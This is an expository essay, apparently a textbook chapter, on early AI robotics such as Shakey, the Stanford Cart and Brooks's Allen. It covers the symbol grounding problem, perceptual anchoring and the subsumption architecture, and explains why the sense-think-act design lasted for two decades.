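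Carnegie Mellon expected a new processor, the Warp, to give the Navlab 100 times as much power for processing images. Thorpe and Kanade list three remaining causes of failure. The Warp would have helped when the sun came out between two pictures and changed all the colours, because the program could have taken pictures more often and adapted in smaller steps. It would not have helped when leaves or snow made the road the same colour as the ground beside it, or when sunlight and shadow were so extreme that the camera recorded no colour in either. Four years later, Thorpe, Hebert and colleagues (1991), in *Toward Autonomous Driving*, still described perception as an obstacle to autonomous vehicles.

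Learning from examples reduced the need to tune programs by hand. Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer from a person's driving, had raised road speeds to over 80 km/h by 1991. But one network trained on a road with tall grass on both sides had trouble after the grass was cut and turned brown.

Away from roads, the ALV relied mainly on a laser scanner, which measured distances directly. Even when these measurements were accurate and up to date, programs that judged obstacles by shape could mistake a dense bush for something solid, because it appeared as a tall cloud of points. The vehicle could have pushed through such a bush.

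## What connects a symbol to a thing: the symbol grounding problem

Shakey's model contained the symbol BOX1, which anyone reading the model took to stand for a box on the floor. The symbol grounding problem is how BOX1 could stand for that box to the robot itself, whether or not anyone reads the model. Critics of classical AI have blamed many of its troubles on ungrounded symbols. For robots, they are partly right. Ungrounded symbols explain failures in which a program used the wrong feature to tell one kind of thing from another, but many other failures had causes that better grounding would not have removed.

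### The Chinese room and the dictionary

The problem owes much to a thought experiment in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in more Chinese characters. He uses the rules to match characters by their shapes and passes other characters out. To the people outside, these are answers to questions about a story, as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

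Some critics answered that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the man inside does not. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The man would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese.

Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a television camera and limbs. Searle answered that some of the characters he receives might come from a camera, and some that he sends out might move a robot's legs, without his knowing it or working any differently. Shakey fits this description well. A patient person could do all of Shakey's computing by hand, including the vision, starting from a list of brightness values, and never find out that the numbers had anything to do with a box.

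In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked what would give such symbols a meaning of their own. He compared a pure symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. Codebreakers sometimes manage something similar with ancient languages because they already have a first language and experience of the world. A computer is like someone trying to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary, which Harnad thought impossible.

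Not every word needs its own connection to the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, treats a dictionary as a network of words that define other words. It looks for a small set from which a reader could learn all the rest through definitions alone. The reader would have to learn the words in that set through the senses or be born knowing them. Similarly, if Shakey's camera supplied the positions of two boxes, a program could calculate whether they were next to each other, so NEXTTO did not need its own vision routine.

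According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Searle's argument is aimed at neural networks as well as symbolic AI, while Harnad's applies only to symbolic AI. Harnad thought the problem could be solved.

### Horses, stripes and zebras

Defenders of symbolic AI usually replied that symbols get their meaning when somebody connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad objected that making this connection is almost the whole problem of explaining thought. It is not a matter of plugging a camera into a finished reasoning program. His own proposal builds symbols up from the senses in three stages:

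1. The system forms *iconic representations*, which are copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors. By comparing them it can judge how alike two horses look.
2. It reduces these to *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them. It can then identify a horse as a horse.
3. It combines the names of its categories into *symbolic representations*. A system that can already identify horses and stripes can use the description "horse with stripes" to recognise the first zebra it meets.

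The copies alone are not enough to identify a horse, because images of horses blend gradually into images of mules and donkeys. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the distinguishing features by naming examples and being corrected. He allowed that some feature detectors might be innate.

Harnad proposed a behavioural test of whether a symbol system is grounded. The system must be able to discriminate, identify and describe all the things its symbols refer to. He added that passing the test would not guarantee that the system had meaning in the subjective sense.

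### The case of BOX1

The symbol BOX1 designated the box by Newell and Simon's definition, because Shakey used it to push the box and changed its route if the camera found the box in a slightly different place. Nilsson, who had helped build Shakey, later defended the physical symbol system hypothesis. He agreed that a robot's symbols need a connection to the world, but argued that perception and action can provide it.

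The connection did not depend on the English name. If a programmer had replaced BOX1 with G0017 throughout the software, Shakey would have pushed the same box to the same place. BOX3, the symbol for the unexpected box in the doorway, is an even better example because the robot created that symbol itself.

But the SRI team had decided in advance what would count as a box. Harnad requires features that distinguish a category's members from anything the system could confuse with them. The team met this requirement mostly by keeping chairs and other easily confused objects out of the rooms.

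An example in Kirsh (1991), in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, helps to show why Shakey's good performance in its prepared rooms proves little about its categories. In the ordinary world, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, so watching somebody sort animals can't reveal which organ they are sorting by. Only a creature with one and not the other would settle it. Similarly, Shakey's object-finding program, LOBLOC, looked for anything with two faces and lower corners, but the robot's behaviour in those rooms also fitted the category "box". Only something like a chair could have shown the difference between the two categories.

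BOX1 therefore had a real connection to one box, through a category that people had fixed. Somebody would have had to write another vision routine for every new kind of object. Whether this counts as grounding depends on the standard. In *Grounding Symbolic Capacity in Robotic Capacity*, Harnad (1995) requires a robot to sort, name, handle and discuss things as well as a person can, and calls anything less a "toy". No robot of the period came near this, including the ones that did their jobs well, so failing Harnad's test can't explain why a particular robot drove into an obstacle.

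### The case of PUSHABLE

PUSHABLE had a much weaker connection to the world than BOX1. When the vision routine found BOX3, it marked the box as pushable without measuring anything relevant to whether it would move. An English reader associates the word with weight, friction and whether the box is bolted down, but the planner used PUSHABLE(BOX3) only to determine which operators it could apply.

Yet Shakey could already detect the resistance of an object that would not move. The planner's operators had no way to use this to change the PUSHABLE entry. The table compares Shakey's method with two others the team could have tried.

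| How the robot sets PUSHABLE | What happens with an immovable box |
|---|---|
| It assumes that every new box is pushable (Shakey's method). | The push fails, and the robot may plan it again. |
| A programmer adds a rule that a failed push deletes the entry. | The push fails once, and the robot looks for another plan. |
| The robot learns from many pushes what immovable boxes look like. | The robot avoids the push if the box looks like ones that resisted before. Otherwise the push fails once. |

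The programmer's rule would probably have taken a few lines of code. It would have stopped the robot from repeating the push, even though a person had chosen both the category and the evidence for it. So the robot lacked a link from a sensor to a symbol. Harnad's argument is useful for locating this fault, but the repair works even if a programmer makes the link.

Learning would help in more varied surroundings. The programmer's rule would be wrong about a box that is only stuck against a wall, since the robot could still push it in another direction. A robot that learned from experience might come to treat boxes near walls differently. But it couldn't learn to tell by sight which of two matching boxes is full of bricks. A person would also have to push them to find out.

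### Losing track of one of two identical boxes

A robot that can reliably tell boxes from chairs can still confuse one box with another. In *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000) gave the name *anchoring* to the engineering problem of creating and maintaining the link between a symbol and the sensor data that come from the same physical object. Every robot that uses symbols for objects has to do this somehow, but they reported that nobody had yet studied it systematically as a problem in itself.

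Their method has three basic functions. *Find* links a symbol to an object that matches a description, such as "a tall green gas bottle". *Track* updates the link while the object is in view, and *reacquire* restores it after the object has been out of sight.

An *anchor* is the record that links a symbol to a physical object. Coradeschi and Loutfi's *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring* describes it as containing the symbol, the latest sensor data from the object, and the best current estimate of properties such as its colour and position. The system also needs a table that connects words to measurements, for example "green" to a range of camera values. Anchoring assumes this table already exists. It keeps track of which green bottle is which, but doesn't explain how "green" gets its meaning, which is part of the wider symbol grounding problem.

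Shakey's position errors could have caused an anchoring failure. Suppose BOX1 and BOX2 look the same and stand side by side, with their centres 3 feet apart. After crossing a large room, the robot is 1.75 feet to one side of its position in the model. If it photographs BOX1, the position it calculates for the box is off by at least as much. If the error is towards BOX2, the calculated position is closer to BOX2's recorded position than to BOX1's, and the program would record BOX1 as BOX2 unless the robot had first corrected its own position by photographing a landmark.

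More than thirty years later, in *Have another look*, Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues tested a robot that worked out this remedy for itself. They put two identical gas bottles in a room, and the robot linked the symbol b1 to one of them. It then left the room and came back. By then its estimate of its own position, based on the turning of its wheels, was too poor to show which bottle was b1. The robot detected the ambiguity, interrupted its main task and made a plan to correct its estimate by driving to a fixed position. After doing so, it picked the right bottle.

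In another test, the correct bottle had a mark on one side that the robot could not see from where it stood. It planned a tour of the two bottles and looked at each until it found the mark. Unlike STRIPS, the planner for these tests could produce plans with branches, such as "look from here, and if there is no mark, look from there".

If two objects both completely match the description of "the bottle I saw before", further looking doesn't help, and Broxvall and colleagues left this case unsolved. If somebody had swapped the two identical bottles while the robot was outside, the robot would probably have corrected its position and then chosen the wrong one. A person who had been out of the room would make the same mistake, despite understanding what a gas bottle is.

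Anchors also need a way to expire. Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a robot that patrols corridors and inspects rubbish bins with a camera and an electronic nose. Each anchor has a "life" value, which falls whenever the robot expects to see the bin and does not. When the value runs out, the system deletes the anchor, a mechanism Shakey lacked for its boxes.

Separating anchoring from reasoning can hide mistakes. Mininger (2019) describes an object that is wrongly given a new identity. A reasoner that works only with the resulting symbols lacks the information to detect the error. The anchoring program also needs knowledge from the reasoner. If a robot cuts an apple in half, the anchoring program should use the robot's knowledge of cutting to look for two objects where there had been one.

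### Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis

Brooks thought that a properly grounded robot would have little use for symbols. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he proposed the *physical grounding hypothesis*, which is that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. The system must extract all its knowledge from sensors and express all its goals as physical action. In his experience, designers who accept this soon have little need for traditional symbols, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and complete, and the robot need only sense the right parts of it often enough.

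He also attacked the idea of a general-purpose description that a vision system could pass to a planner. In a classic AI puzzle, a monkey has to climb on a box to reach some bananas. A program can solve it with a description of where the box and the bananas are, but that description is useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten.

Shakey did not meet Brooks's standard, since people had typed in most of its model. But a robot can get its knowledge from its own sensors and still store it as symbols, so the two parts of Brooks's position need separate evidence. Few roboticists would dispute that a robot needs good contact with its surroundings. Doing without a stored description is harder to defend for Shakey's tasks. When an experimenter asked Shakey to block a door with BOX2, the robot was two rooms away from the box. Its camera could not see through walls, so it had to either store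 something about the box or search for it.

Brooks based his case partly on evolution. He dated single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago and writing to less than 5,000 years ago, and took this to suggest that reasoning is fairly simple once an animal can move about and sense its surroundings. He considered the opposite reading, that progress sped up because symbols were the key invention, but rejected it on the grounds that mobile robots based on symbols had performed worse than physically grounded ones. This is weak evidence about symbols, because the two groups of robots had different tasks and his had newer hardware. Brooks wrote that comparison was sometimes hard because the two camps tackled human abilities in a different order.

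Harnad agreed with Brooks that sensors were important but doubted that robots could do without symbols. He found it hard to see how a skill like following a wall could grow into the ability to understand "zebra" as "striped horse". Still, he was ready to accept the result if somebody built a robot with the full range of human abilities and no internal symbols.

### The frame problem as a symptom

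Harnad (1993), in *Problems, Problems*, argued that the frame problem is a symptom of missing grounding. People read English meanings into a program's symbols and credit it with understanding a situation, until it does something that no one with that understanding would do. Harnad's example is a system that appears to know a great deal about a room, but then behaves as if everything in it stops existing when one leaves. In his view, adding more ungrounded sentences will never fix this.

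This is wrong for the logical version of the problem. Under Reiter's axioms or the STRIPS convention, a program treats a box as still in its room after the robot leaves, even if the program has never had a camera. Connecting the symbols to sensors would not have solved the problem. A robot with an excellent box detector still needs some rule or habit for boxes it can no longer see. In the Yale shooting problem, a reasoner with a sensor for loaded guns would still need a way to work out what to expect while nobody is looking.

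Harnad's argument is stronger on the wider problem of relevance. A robot that had pulled many wagons might have learned that things on a wagon move with it, which could draw its attention to the bomb in Dennett's story. The robot would still need a way to recall the relevant experience when needed, and grounding alone does not provide one.

His warning about reading too much into symbols does apply to Shakey. Anyone who understood the English word "push" would expect the PUSH operator to account for a pushed box blocking a door, which it did not. But Harnad explicitly excluded faults that, like this one, could be fixed by adding one more piece of knowledge.

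### Leaving grounding until later

Kirsh sets out classical AI researchers' case for putting the problem off. Robots with different bodies will each need their own way of connecting concepts to the world, but they may need the same concepts, so researchers can study the concepts first. On this view, such study already explains a good deal, including how a reasoner draws inferences and how it can use what it learned about astronomy to make a calendar.

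Kirsh then argues against this position. He says that whether a set of concepts is adequate depends on what a robot can perceive, what it can do and what it is trying to achieve. In one of his examples, a hand that yields to an object's shape can grasp the object by moving to roughly its middle and closing. Researchers once assumed that a robot had to work out the object's three-dimensional shape and then plan the movement of every finger joint, but the yielding hand makes most of that work unnecessary.

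Shakey's UNBLOCKED predicate shows that even a simple concept can depend on the robot's body. A doorway with a box beside it may be clear for a narrow robot and blocked for a wide one. If the team had given Shakey a wider base, the planner could have kept the same logic, but the predicate would have needed a new test. Once the clear doors are known, though, proving that a route leads through three rooms does not depend on the robot's width. Kirsh expects the body's importance to vary by problem, from problems like grasping, which nobody can even state correctly without considering the body, to word problems and puzzles, where it hardly matters. The SRI team's decision to work on planning separately was therefore reasonable for finding routes through rooms, but less so for pushing things.

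### Who supplies the meaning

In 2008 the AI researcher Luc Steels declared the symbol grounding problem solved. He based this on experiments in which artificial agents developed their own categories and words by playing language games. In a typical game, two agents look at the same coloured samples. The speaker picks one, finds a category that distinguishes it from the others and says its word for that category. The hearer guesses which sample the speaker meant. Both agents then adjust their categories and words based on whether the guess was right. Over many games, a group of agents can develop a shared vocabulary without programmers supplying it.

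This goes well beyond Shakey, whose programmers wrote every predicate, but the experimenters still chose the game, the sensors and what counted as success. Such choices matter because the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi had earlier proposed that a solution must not build meanings into the system at the start or import them from people later. They examined the main proposals of the previous fifteen years and concluded that each one broke this condition. Harnad's neural network, for example, learns "horse" from the corrections of a person who already has the concept.

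The condition seems too strict as a test for robots. Children also learn many words from people who correct them, and some human grounding may be innate, according to Harnad's dictionary study. If outside help disqualifies a robot's symbols, it would seem to disqualify a child's too. The condition is more useful for identifying who connected the symbols to things. In Shakey's case this was nearly always the SRI team, who would have had to make more of these connections for every new kind of object.

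*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) compares Floridi's and Steels's versions of the problem and proposes a third. The paper calls it unsatisfactory to tell engineers that they will fail because a philosophical problem remains unsolved. Robots have improved a great deal without any agreement about what meaning is, which supports this complaint.

### Which failures grounding explains

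Searle's argument can't explain any robot's failure. The man in the Chinese room gives perfect answers without understanding Chinese, so a lack of understanding, in Searle's sense, can't be the reason a robot gives wrong ones. Any explanation has to come from the connection between the robot's symbols and its sensors.

One way to test whether a robot failed because its symbols lacked meaning is to imagine a person in its place, with the same sensor data and a normal understanding of the words. If the person would make the same mistake, the lack of meaning was not the cause.

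The Autonomous Land Vehicle's trouble with bushes looks like a true grounding failure, because height was a poor way to tell which things would stop a vehicle. Somebody who knew about bushes might have recognised one in the same laser measurements, or at least tried a gentle push. The fault is the same as with PUSHABLE, except that the vehicle had a bad test rather than no test at all.

A machine that learns its own features may learn poor ones. ALVINN learned from examples, as Harnad's proposal would recommend, but the network that had trouble with cut grass had apparently come to rely on something about the grass that was unrelated to the road's position.

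The Stanford Cart had an anchoring failure on its outdoor run, when its model ended up with several entries for the same obstacle because of a bad estimate of how far the Cart had moved. Moravec could correct that estimate without changing what the program counted as an obstacle.

Grounding does not help explain failures caused by slipping wheels or outdated models. If somebody shuts a door after Shakey has photographed it, the model is out of date and DOORSTATUS(DOOR1, OPEN) is false. Saying that the symbol has lost its connection to the door only repeats this. A person who saw the same picture and then walked on with closed eyes would hit the door too.

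## Why the design lasted for two decades

Robot builders discovered many of these faults early. By 1972 the Shakey team had described its first step towards general vision as very small, and the MIT group had found that a simple chain of programs from camera to arm did not work. Yet sense-think-act remained the standard design until about 1985. One reason is that most AI researchers never had to make the whole cycle work. They specialised in one stage, often tested their programs in simulated worlds, and assumed somebody else would supply the other stages.

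### Leaving vision to others

SRI wanted Shakey to "function independently in realistic environments". The project's first 1966 report, which Nilsson reprints, set four ground rules. A large computer would control a vehicle in real time. The hardware would stay simple, with no jointed limbs or delicate hands. The team would do no extensive research on visual pattern recognition. The robot's surroundings would be large, even if their contents were simple at first, so that the team had to find efficient ways of storing a model of them.

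Two of these rules relied on progress elsewhere. The team expected small, powerful computers to arrive eventually, and wrote that research on perception "could and should continue independently". The computers arrived long after the project ended, and the vision methods were not ready in time for Shakey.

Kuipers and colleagues recall that Charles Rosen, the driving force behind Shakey, wanted to combine planning, learning, vision and language in one system for the first time. The ground rule only set priorities for one team, and leaving vision to others did more harm when whole fields did it.

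In *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), Brooks describes an "implicit intellectual pact" between three fields. Computer vision would turn images into descriptions of the world, AI would use those descriptions to reason and plan, and robotics would handle physical movement. Each field could assume the others would do their part. In his other 1991 paper, Brooks adds that vision researchers expected to have world models ready by the time the reasoning programs needed them.

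Brooks is the only source for the claim that such a pact existed, and he was arguing for a rival design. An unwritten agreement is also hard to confirm. The 1966 ground rule, however, shows that one laboratory had the same expectation. Brooks also quotes a 1984 textbook that defines the task of vision as inferring the objects that produced an image, including their shapes, positions, colours and sizes. A planner might use that kind of description, but the definition doesn't show that anyone had promised to deliver it to planners.

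The division could hide a mismatch between the parts. Brooks notes that AI programs usually worked with descriptions that were less geometric than those vision researchers hoped to produce or roboticists needed. A planner might use only the fact that one block was on top of another, while controlling a robot arm required knowing where to grip the block. Researchers could work on either problem for years without finding out whether their programs would work together.

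### One successful run

In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy complained that much of the field had the "look ma, no hands" disease. In the typical case he describes, somebody programs a computer to do something no computer has done before, then writes a paper pointing out that the computer did it, often without coherently explaining how the program works. His example was a newsletter that printed the scores of games from a computer chess tournament without explaining why a program had missed the right move.

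Almost two decades later, Brooks made a similar complaint that researchers in vision, robotics and AI built systems to illustrate their ideas but ran few controlled experiments and collected little quantitative data. The two men disagreed about how to build intelligent machines, so their agreement on this point is fairly strong evidence that the complaint was justified. Among the exceptions, Freddy's builders reported how often it completed an assembly, and Moravec reran the Cart's program on stored pictures to find out which change would have helped.

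Comparisons also required many runs. To measure how much Shakey gained by checking its plans during execution, the SRI team could have run the task of blocking a door with BOX2 twenty times with the checks and twenty times without. Judging by distance traveled, those forty runs would have taken up most of the robot's working life, and they would have compared only two versions of the same design.

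A single demonstration could persuade people who had not worked on it that a problem was solved. According to Brooks, the success of Roberts's program on carefully lit blocks led people to think that computers could reliably find lines in pictures. He notes that Thomas Evans cited Roberts when discussing how a program that solved puzzles about geometric figures might get its line drawings. Brooks also argues that MIT's block-copying arm made programs such as Terry Winograd's, which held conversations about simulated blocks, seem legitimate. If one program could see and move real blocks, it seemed that others could be connected to the world later. This is Brooks's interpretation of what his colleagues believed, and Evans's citation is weak evidence for it.

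Brooks's side had the same weakness. He admits that supporters of the new robots often based their arguments on the performance of robots they had built themselves, and that the field needed more comparisons.

### The cost of a real robot

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, time-sharing became well established at the larger laboratories. It let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals, so a researcher could write a program, run it and correct it in one sitting. Work with a robot was much slower. Brooks estimates that it made developing the "intelligent" parts of a system at least ten times slower, and probably a hundred. He is the only source for these figures and gives no measurements.

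Moravec's history of the Stanford Cart shows how much time hardware work could take. Stanford's mechanical engineers had built the Cart in the early 1960s to study remote control of a lunar vehicle. The AI laboratory got it for free, but without its video and radio equipment. Rod Schmidt spent over two years restoring it almost single-handedly, including 18 months on a television transmitter.

The next student, Bruce Baumgart, planned to have the Cart find its position by comparing its camera's view with pictures drawn from a detailed world model. The drawing program worked reasonably well, but a faulty control link sent the vehicle in the opposite direction one time in three. The laboratory assigned several new students to the Cart, and each moved on to something else within a year.

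Moravec repaired the control link, but in 1973 he drove the Cart off a ramp and battery acid spilled into the electronics. He then spent nine months trying to repair or replace the transmitter. SRI refused to lend him the transmitter from Shakey, a robot it had already retired. A commercial transmitter cost $4,000, about ten times what the laboratory had ever spent on the Cart's hardware, but considerably less than it had paid in salaries while Schmidt and Moravec built transmitters by hand.

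McCarthy agreed to buy one if Moravec first showed that he could do the vision work. Moravec wrote a suitable program in a month. By then, the two students had spent 27 months on transmitters. The comparison fits Brooks's lower figure but is rough, because the program only had to match features between two pictures and estimate their distance.

Moravec called the Cart "the poor relation" of Stanford's Hand-Eye project, which worked with robot arms. So the laboratory did spend money on robots, but not on the Cart. His account is only his own memory of one laboratory, but a student who read it would have had good reason to choose a project without a vehicle.

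### Worlds made of blocks

A program that worked with simulated blocks needed no robot hardware, such as a transmitter. It could start from typed statements, all of them true, that block A was on block B and block B was on the table. When it moved a block, the block ended up exactly where it was supposed to.

These worlds soon became dull, because there is little to do with blocks except stack them. Brooks describes three responses from researchers, none of which required a camera. Some moved to other subjects that were just as simple but had more interesting names for things. Others made the blocks more complicated, as Scott Fahlman did in 1974 by adding balance and friction. A third group began to write down everyday knowledge for programs to reason with, which grew into a large field of its own.

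The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) gives separate evidence of this move away from robots. James Lighthill, the Cambridge mathematician who wrote the main survey, found that many theorists no longer thought research on robot reasoning needed a physical machine. Some worked on imaginary table tops and supplied the positions of the blocks as statements. Lighthill attributed this to the unexpected difficulty of coordinating a camera and an arm, even in simple situations. On his account, researchers left robots partly because the robots had done badly, so fewer people remained to find out why.

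Faster computers made it easier for researchers to keep using the design. Brooks points out that programs could search more possibilities each year, so researchers felt they were making progress even when their methods had not changed.

### Sponsors and critics

DARPA, then called ARPA, funded Shakey. The project's military visitors did not always share the team's interests, and one general asked whether the robot could carry a 36-inch blade. The project ended in 1972 when, according to Kuipers and colleagues, DARPA shifted its support from robotics to programs built on expert knowledge and a national project on speech understanding. The team still had ideas, though the robot had fallen short of their original hopes.

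Nilsson (2013) recalls in *Consulting Systems* that the SRI group looked for a way to continue its planning and vision research while meeting DARPA's interest in military uses. It settled on equipment maintenance, repair and training, where the computer would plan the work and a person would carry it out. The planning research could therefore continue without the robot, and the person could correct small errors that would have stopped Shakey.

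In Britain, the Science Research Council had asked Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI because it was receiving more requests for money. After a two-month survey, he wrote that early hopes for a robot with human-like coordination and common sense had "ended up gravely disappointed". Programs needed a great deal of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes, even against a plain background. He also blamed the combinatorial explosion for disappointments across AI, and thought programs succeeded only when people built in detailed knowledge of a particular task.

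Lighthill compared AI with ordinary engineering, which had produced an automatic landing system for aircraft with a required failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy replied that such a system has radio signals to guide it and a runway that is guaranteed to be clear, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip with cows and potholes would need AI. His reply is sound, but Shakey also relied on a prepared environment. Its rooms had dark baseboards to guide it and almost no obstacles.

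Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist who wrote a response for the same volume, denied that the field was disenchanted and said a visit to MIT would dispel the impression. According to the introduction to the online edition, the report nevertheless caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the research council that lasted almost a decade. Lighthill had asked whether general-purpose robots were worth building, not whether they should sense, plan and act differently, so his report gave researchers a reason to leave robotics but no other design to try.

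Dreyfus had predicted in the 1960s that AI's early success on small, well-defined problems would not carry over to everyday ones. Kuipers and colleagues remember him as arguing that AI was impossible in principle, and Rosen dismissed such critics as "naysayers". Dreyfus was right that the robots would stall, but his main reason was the problem of relevance, and the robots stalled before they reached it. His argument also gave engineers little idea of what to build instead.

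### The case for simple worlds

Scientists often begin with a simplified case. McCarthy defended chess as a test problem on these grounds, quoting a Soviet computer scientist who called it the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. McCarthy argued that researchers should choose such problems for what they can teach about representing information and solving problems.

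Studying a simple case is defensible when it keeps the difficulty that researchers want to study. Shakey's seven rooms kept the difficulty of route planning, since the planner still had to choose among doors and recover from a blocked one. But the rooms were a poor test of vision, because the team had removed most of the shadows, markings and clutter that make it hard.

Sutherland defended real robots because people who prepare a program's input do much of the processing themselves without noticing. He wrote that nobody had realised how messy most pictures of the three-dimensional world were until researchers tried to make machines process them.

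Moravec learned a similar lesson from the Cart. Before he built its sliding camera, he tried to measure distances by comparing pictures taken as the vehicle rolled forward. The program got the wrong answer 10 to 20 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, it would have had only a 1 to 12 per cent chance of completing 20 steps without one. Moravec would not have needed the sliding camera in a simulation with perfect measurements.

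The Shakey project also produced methods that are still in use. The best known is A* (pronounced "A-star"), which finds the shortest route through a set of points. It scores each point by adding the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left, usually the straight-line distance to the goal.

Suppose a robot can go first to point P, 4 feet away, or to point Q, 6 feet away. The goal is 10 feet from P and 6 feet from Q in a straight line, so the estimated totals are 14 feet through P and 12 feet through Q. A* tries Q first. If an obstacle makes the rest of that route 9 feet long, its total rises to 15 feet. That is more than the estimate for P, so A* checks P before accepting the route through Q. If the way from P is clear, A* chooses the 14-foot route through P. A* always finds a shortest route as long as its estimates are never too high.

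Leading journals rejected the paper on A* before another journal published it in 1968. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who largely agreed with Lighthill, cited the paper's central theorem as a general principle that AI research had found, although he doubted there were many more. Kuipers and colleagues report that most route-finding programs for maps use some version of A*, and that the Mars rover Curiosity uses a later version that can handle partly unknown terrain.

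Planners no longer use the STRIPS program itself, but most still represent actions by their preconditions and effects, as STRIPS did. These include planners for video games and for production at an Australian brewery. The team's vision work also produced an improved method for finding straight lines in pictures, which some cars use to warn drivers who drift out of their lane.

Researchers had some reason to stay with the design despite its failures, because work on its parts kept producing useful results. But those parts could be useful even if the complete robot failed. For example, A* can plan a route on any map, whether the map comes from a robot's camera or from a surveyor.

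## Robots built without a central world model

In 1986 Rodney Brooks described a robot with no central model of its surroundings and no single controlling program. The robot, Allen, moved around an ordinary MIT laboratory for a few hours without hitting furniture or people. According to Gat, the design started "a firestorm of interest" in autonomous robots. Brooks's group later built a robot that collected drinks cans and another that walked over obstacles on six legs. These machines showed that a robot can do some things well without a full model. But nobody gave them Shakey's tasks, some of which depend on things the robot cannot currently sense.

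### Layers instead of stages

Earlier builders had divided a robot's control system by function, with separate programs for sensing, modelling, planning and movement. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, objected that such a robot can do nothing until every program in the chain exists, and that changing one program often means changing its neighbours. He divided the system by behaviour instead. Each layer runs all the way from sensors to motors and adds one kind of behaviour. He planned eight levels:

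- Level 0: avoid contact with objects, whether or not they move.
- Level 1: wander without hitting things.
- Level 2: explore by heading for distant places that look reachable.
- Level 3: build a map and plan routes.
- Level 4: notice changes in the "static" surroundings.
- Level 5: reason about identifiable objects and do tasks with them.
- Level 6: make and carry out plans that change the world.
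- Level 7: reason about how objects behave and modify plans accordingly.

In 1986 levels 0 and 1 worked, and level 2 worked in part. Shakey's task of blocking a particular door with a particular box belongs at levels 5 and 6. The list shows that Brooks had not yet turned against models. In the same paper he calls map making "of crucial importance" and requires the robot to model the world in three dimensions. His slogan that the world is its own best model appears in his 1990 paper.

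The builder debugs level 0, never alters it again, and adds level 1 on top. Level 1 can read the signals inside level 0 and replace some of them with its own. Brooks named this the *subsumption architecture* because higher layers can subsume, or take over, the role of lower ones. The lower layers keep running, so if a higher layer fails to produce an answer in time, the robot still behaves sensibly, though more simply.

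Each layer consists of small modules that run side by side and send each other short messages along fixed connections. A module is a *finite state machine*, a program that is always in one of a few states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The modules share no memory, and a new message overwrites an old one even if the receiving module has not yet used it. One module can interfere with another by replacing its incoming messages (*suppression*) or blocking its outgoing ones (*inhibition*).

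### A person steps in front of Allen

Allen was about 17 inches across and 30 inches high, with a ring of twelve sonar sensors that measured distance by timing echoes. Brooks had meant a camera-based program to choose its destinations, but that program was not ready. A sonar program chose them instead, usually picking the most distant point in the room.

Suppose Allen is heading for the far end of a room when a person steps in front of it:

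1. The Sonar module turns the twelve readings into a rough map of nearby obstacles, centred on the robot.
2. If something is dead ahead, the Collide module sends a halt message, and Allen stops rolling.
3. The Feelforce module treats each detected object as a push away from it. The push weakens with the square of the distance. Feelforce adds all the pushes together.
4. The Avoid module, in the wandering layer, combines this total with the heading that the exploring layer has requested. The result points roughly towards the destination but to one side of the person.
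5. Avoid's command suppresses the one from Runaway, the level 0 module that would simply have made Allen retreat. Allen turns and rolls off on the new heading.
6. The exploring layer adds up Allen's actual movements from the turning of its wheels and sends new headings until the robot is near its original destination.

Suppose the person is 45 degrees to the left of Allen's path, and the push from 2 feet away is as strong as the pull of the destination. At 4 feet, the push is a quarter as strong and turns Allen about 12 degrees to the right. At 2 feet, it turns Allen about 67 degrees. If the person walks away, the push disappears with the next readings, and Allen has no stored entry to delete.

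Shakey's reaction to a person in its path would have depended on its model of the room. In a room with known contents, it would have kept rolling until it touched the person, corrected its estimate of its own position and set off again, possibly hitting the same person. In the "mystery room", it might have added the person to the model as a new object, which could have stayed there after the person left.

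Some of this difference comes from the sensors. Sonar gives distances directly, whereas Shakey had to work them out from a picture. But a robot with a central model can use sonar too. Brooks notes that Hilare, the Toulouse robot, already used it to detect nearby obstacles. Shakey also had reflexes, though only physical contact triggered them. Allen's advantage was that it could steer around a person without waiting for a planner to receive an updated model.

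Allen stored only the direction and distance of its destination, which it updated by counting wheel turns. It could not detect wheel slip, so its position estimate could drift as Shakey's did. Brooks's simulations used errors of up to 5 per cent, or up to a foot over a straight run of 20 feet.

The real Allen hit nothing in hours of running, but Brooks adds that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly". Two people together could herd it through a doorway. Sometimes a sonar error made it choose a destination behind a wall. The push of the wall then nearly cancelled the pull of the destination, and Allen stopped. After a few seconds it looked for somewhere else to go. This is acceptable for a robot that only explores, but one that had to reach the next room would need to find the door.

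### Herbert and Genghis

The robot Herbert was designed to wander through offices, take empty drinks cans from people's desks and carry them back to its starting point. It had 24 small processors, 30 infrared sensors for detecting nearby obstacles, an arm, and a laser scanner with a range of about 12 feet. Jonathan Connell, who programmed it, allowed no module to retain anything for longer than three seconds.

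Herbert's behaviours sent each other no messages. When the laser program found something shaped like a can, it drove the robot until the arm was lined up with it. The arm's modules monitored the wheels, and the arm began to search when they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

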